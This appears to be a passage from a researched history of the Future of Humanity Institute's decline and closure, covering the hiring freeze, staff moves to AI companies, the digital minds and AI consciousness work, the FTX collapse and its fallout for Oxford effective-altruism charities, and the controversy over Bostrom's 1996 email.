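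AI companies had also been recruiting from FHI's circle long before the freeze. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at the institute before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Evans lists 12 people he mentored between 2016 and 2018, and six of them have since worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Of the four he was mentoring in 2022, three have worked at OpenAI. The list shows that moving to a company was an ordinary next step for young researchers around FHI when the institute was still growing. Not all of these people were FHI employees, and the list doesn't show when they took the jobs, so it isn't clear from the list whether the companies attracted researchers more strongly in 2022.

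Better offers and poor management explain a good deal about why particular people left, but the hiring freeze is the main reason FHI shrank. FHI had replaced people who left before the freeze, but afterwards each departure was close to a permanent loss. The remaining staff had fewer colleagues and less support, which gave them more reason to leave too. Singh described FHI's end as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

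### The digital minds programme

FHI had been interested in digital minds for years before it had a programme on them. In 2006 Bostrom published a paper on whether running the same conscious mind on two computers at once creates twice as much experience as running it on one. Sandberg reports that the answer turned out to depend on how the copies are implemented, and that Bostrom thought a mind could have a fractional amount of an experience.

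The programme began in FHI's final years under the philosopher Robert Long. It looked at what the possibility of sentient AI should mean for ethics and policy, a subject close to that of the *Propositions*. But Long's best-known work was on the narrower problem of how to tell whether an AI is conscious.

In August 2023 Long and Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* with 17 co-authors, including neuroscientists and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They worked out what each of the leading scientific theories of consciousness would require of a computer. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind has many specialised parts working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that broadcasts it to all of them. Researchers can then check whether an AI has such parts and such a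 space. The group drew up 14 indicators of this kind and checked existing systems against them. It concluded that no AI of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

This method has an advantage over asking a chatbot whether it is conscious, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Like the *Propositions*, though, it relies on substrate independence, which the group adopted as a working hypothesis. It will not persuade anyone who rejects that view. The verdict on existing systems is also more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

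Butlin was still at FHI when the report came out, but Long had moved to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Long later co-founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare and moral status of AI systems, and Butlin joined him there.

### Who stayed

Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Hammond and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, stayed until FHI closed in 2024. Kulveit, who had led the COVID-19 forecasting project, left in 2023. Late that year the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of anyone who remained.

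Those who stayed kept publishing. In September 2022 Sandberg and four co-authors, including Dafoe, released a paper on differential technology development, the idea that societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For instance, a vaccine platform that works against many viruses should ideally be developed before tools that make it easy to engineer new ones. The same year Elise Bohan, another FHI researcher, published *Future Superhuman*, a book about transhumanism.

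Of the last members, Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and directs its research, according to his *Media resources and contact information* page. Ough found Ord and Fin Moorhouse, Ord's former research assistant at FHI, at Forethought in 2025, but neither is now on its staff list. Ord is again a senior researcher at the University of Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* page. The initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which funded FHI at the start.

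## What did the collapse of FTX do to the institute and its Oxford network?

While FHI shrank in 2022, the movement around it was receiving large amounts of money. Much of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had promised to give away his entire fortune. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November.

### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

William MacAskill drew Bankman-Fried into effective altruism in 2012, according to the Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’ dream*. Bankman-Fried took up "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to do good by donating much of the salary. By 2014 he was giving away half of what he earned as a trader in New York. He later worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), then founded Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, and later FTX, where customers traded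 and stored cryptocurrency. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that estimates of his wealth had once exceeded $22 billion.

The Future Fund was the longtermist arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. In its first public update, that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported committing about $132 million across 262 grants and investments, more than six times what Open Philanthropy had ever given FHI.

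The fund was experimenting with ways to spend money quickly. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to make grants, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. These people made 168 of the grants, worth $31 million. The fund also held an open call and accepted 69 of over 1,700 applications. The fund's own staff found only 25 of the grants, but those were worth about $73 million, more than half the total.

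The fund had a small staff with close ties to Oxford. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, was chief executive, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Avital Balwit, who had worked with FHI's Owain Evans. Beckstead and Aschenbrenner had each co-written a paper in the Global Priorities Institute's working paper series. One of the fund's biggest grants, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, which both Beckstead and MacAskill advised. Another $13.9 million was for CEA.

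FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas. Ough writes that for one summer it seemed that every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, was travelling back and forth. Lewis Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

### November 2022

At the start of November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had created. The token was worth little unless people trusted FTX, so trouble at either company could bring down both. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

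The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues said in a statement that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Ough's book wrongly dates the collapse to October.

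### Did FHI lose any money?

There is no sign that FHI itself ever held a Future Fund grant. *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list from July 2022, mentions FHI in only one of its 112 entries. That entry is a $7,500 grant to a student, Maxwell Tabarrok, to spend a summer at FHI studying differential technology development and the link between economic growth and existential risk.

The list's entries add up to about $91 million, and it leaves out more than half of the fund's grants and nearly a third of the money. The missing grants could include one to FHI, and its staff could have received money personally. But the fund published most of its large grants, and the Faculty's freeze covered fundraising as well as hiring, so FHI would have struggled to accept a large one. If the freeze did prevent FHI from taking such a grant, it also protected FHI from having to pay the money back.

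The bankruptcy did not affect FHI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, which lists eight grants to the institute worth $20.4 million in all. The EA Forum entry on FHI mentions one other funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given nearly $250,000. FHI could not spend all the money it already had, so a general shortage of longtermist funding would have hurt it less than most of its neighbours.

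FTX's collapse may have deprived FHI of a chance to become an independent institute. Senior staff had discussed leaving Oxford, and Bankman-Fried, who was in a hurry to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on longtermist projects, would have been an obvious backer. This is speculation, as nobody is known to have asked him for the money. The staff held back because they were reluctant to give up the university, which no donor could have replaced.

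### Repayments and an inquiry

The collapse hit FHI's neighbours in Trajan House much harder. CEA was legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that also included Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours. The two charities eventually repaid $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' December 2023 statement *EV updates*. The British charity paid about $4.2 million of this, roughly 6 per cent of its income in the year to June 2022, which Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* gives as £55.7 million.

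The British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, eight days after the bankruptcy. It set the FTX money aside and barred two trustees with links to FTX from decisions about it. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission did not name them, but the descriptions fit Beckstead and MacAskill. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December 2022, and both trustees resigned during it.

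The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" once FTX collapsed, but it found faults in how the charity had been run before then. It had not always been clear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and as its income grew, it failed to follow or regularly review its own financial policies. Still, the Commission found no evidence that anyone had mishandled a conflict over FTX money or acted against the charity's interests.

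Both sides have quoted the Commission's findings selectively. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed a finding of "no wrongdoing" but left out the criticisms. The Oxford Clarion reported that the charity had not monitored its conflicts of interest with FTX, but not that the Commission found no harm from them.

Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and read tens of thousands of messages and documents. According to Effective Ventures, Mintz found nothing to suggest that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. The charities did not publish the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly Mintz looked into warnings that didn't allege fraud.

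When it announced the repayments, Effective Ventures also said it would turn all its projects into independent organisations, partly because the events of the previous year had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many together. Giving What We Can completed its separation in August 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that it planned to leave in July 2025 together with a grant-making project. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures (2025) expected to finish the separations within about a year and to wind itself up in 2026 or later.

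Effective Ventures also owned Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford that it used for events. The donors behind it reconsidered after funding for work on catastrophic risks fell. The house sold in November 2025 at a loss of $14.5 million, according to Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss*.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has recovered. The number of people engaging with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, according to the centre's *Building sustainable momentum*.

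The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), FHI's sister institute in the Faculty, does not appear on the July 2022 list of grants. It closed at the end of July 2025, more than two and a half years after the bankruptcy. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure and does not link it to FTX.

### The individual grantees

Some of the people worst affected were researchers who were counting on a grant. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the Future Fund to cover his fees and living costs. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

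Grantees who had already been paid worried that they would have to return the money. Under American bankruptcy law, the administrators of a failed company can sue to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, most easily those from the final 90 days, and share the money among its creditors. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and said they might sue those who refused. One lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, but none of the grantees he had spoken to had yet received a formal demand.

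FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations, and the administrators' lawyers pursued the largest first, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Some recipients settled anyway. BERI, a Californian non-profit that supports university research groups, returned all its FTX money. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum, advised that grantees should be safe if they had neither been sued nor agreed to extend the deadline.

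### Did effective altruism share the blame?

MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he did not know which was stronger, his rage at Bankman-Fried or his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He insisted that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and quoted passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm for a greater good. Kahn pointed out that those passages opposed harmful acts partly because the bad publicity eventually damages the cause. Someone who expected never to be caught could accept that argument and still commit fraud.

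Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had paid for most of FHI's growth, was harsher. He wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that either was bad.

People also disputed what members of the movement had known. In the comments under the Future Fund team's resignation statement, Kerry Vaughan, a former CEA employee, wrote that many of Alameda's first employees had left together in 2018 over Bankman-Fried's recklessness with money and unfair treatment of his co-founders. Vaughan believed that leading effective altruists had heard about this, but did not accuse them of knowing about fraud. One person who had left Alameda at the time called Vaughan's account inaccurate and denied any conspiracy. Another thought it overstated but basically right, and said Bankman-Fried thought rules did not apply to him, but did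 not blame effective altruism for his character.

Mintz's finding doesn't settle this, because a person can ignore signs of bad character without knowing of any crime. The trustees of Our World in Data, an Oxford-based statistics website, carried out checks and turned down $7.5 million offered by the Future Fund, which suggests that more caution was possible. The website's founder did not tell Kahn what the checks had found.

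FHI took no part in these decisions, but it shared a building and several prominent people with those who did. Ough writes that Bankman-Fried's deceit "tarred" FHI along with the rest of the movement. It may also have hardened the Faculty against the institute, but Ough offers only conjecture: "one can imagine the disgruntlement in the Ryle room", a room in the Faculty's building. He quotes no member of the Faculty on the subject. An Oxford Clarion article presents FHI as the next to fall after Effective Ventures, but it also quotes FHI's statement that its troubles with the Faculty went back to 2020.

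GPI's survival also counts against the idea. GPI employed MacAskill, so it would have been the more natural target if the Faculty had wanted to distance itself from FTX, yet it outlived FHI by 15 months. At most, the scandal gave people who already disliked FHI another reason to want it closed.

### Bostrom's email and the closure

Less than two months after the bankruptcy, FHI had a scandal of its own. On 9 January 2023, Anders Sandberg posted on Twitter an apology by Bostrom for an email Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. In the email, as an example of a blunt and offensive way of putting things, Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear it. Bostrom had learned that Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, was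 likely to publish the email.

Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email and had apologised for it within a day of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care can cause differences in cognitive ability, and that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres and others took this as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive".

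The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI, which left the institute without a functioning head for about seven months. The staff wanted to know how this affected their own positions, but Ough was told that the university refused to discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

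A few months later the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

Bostrom says that when Oxford attributed the closure to its lack of capacity to manage FHI, he asked whether the email had contributed, and the university said it had not. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but Ough does not report that anyone asked the same question about FTX. The bankruptcy, the email and the suspension all happened within three months, during the freeze, so nobody outside the university can tell how much each one affected the decision.

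In 2019, FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute, and many of them suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. When they gathered in a pub after the closure, Ord told them that FHI's death had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

The Faculty remained interested in the subject. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with an entirely new staff, to do "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing.
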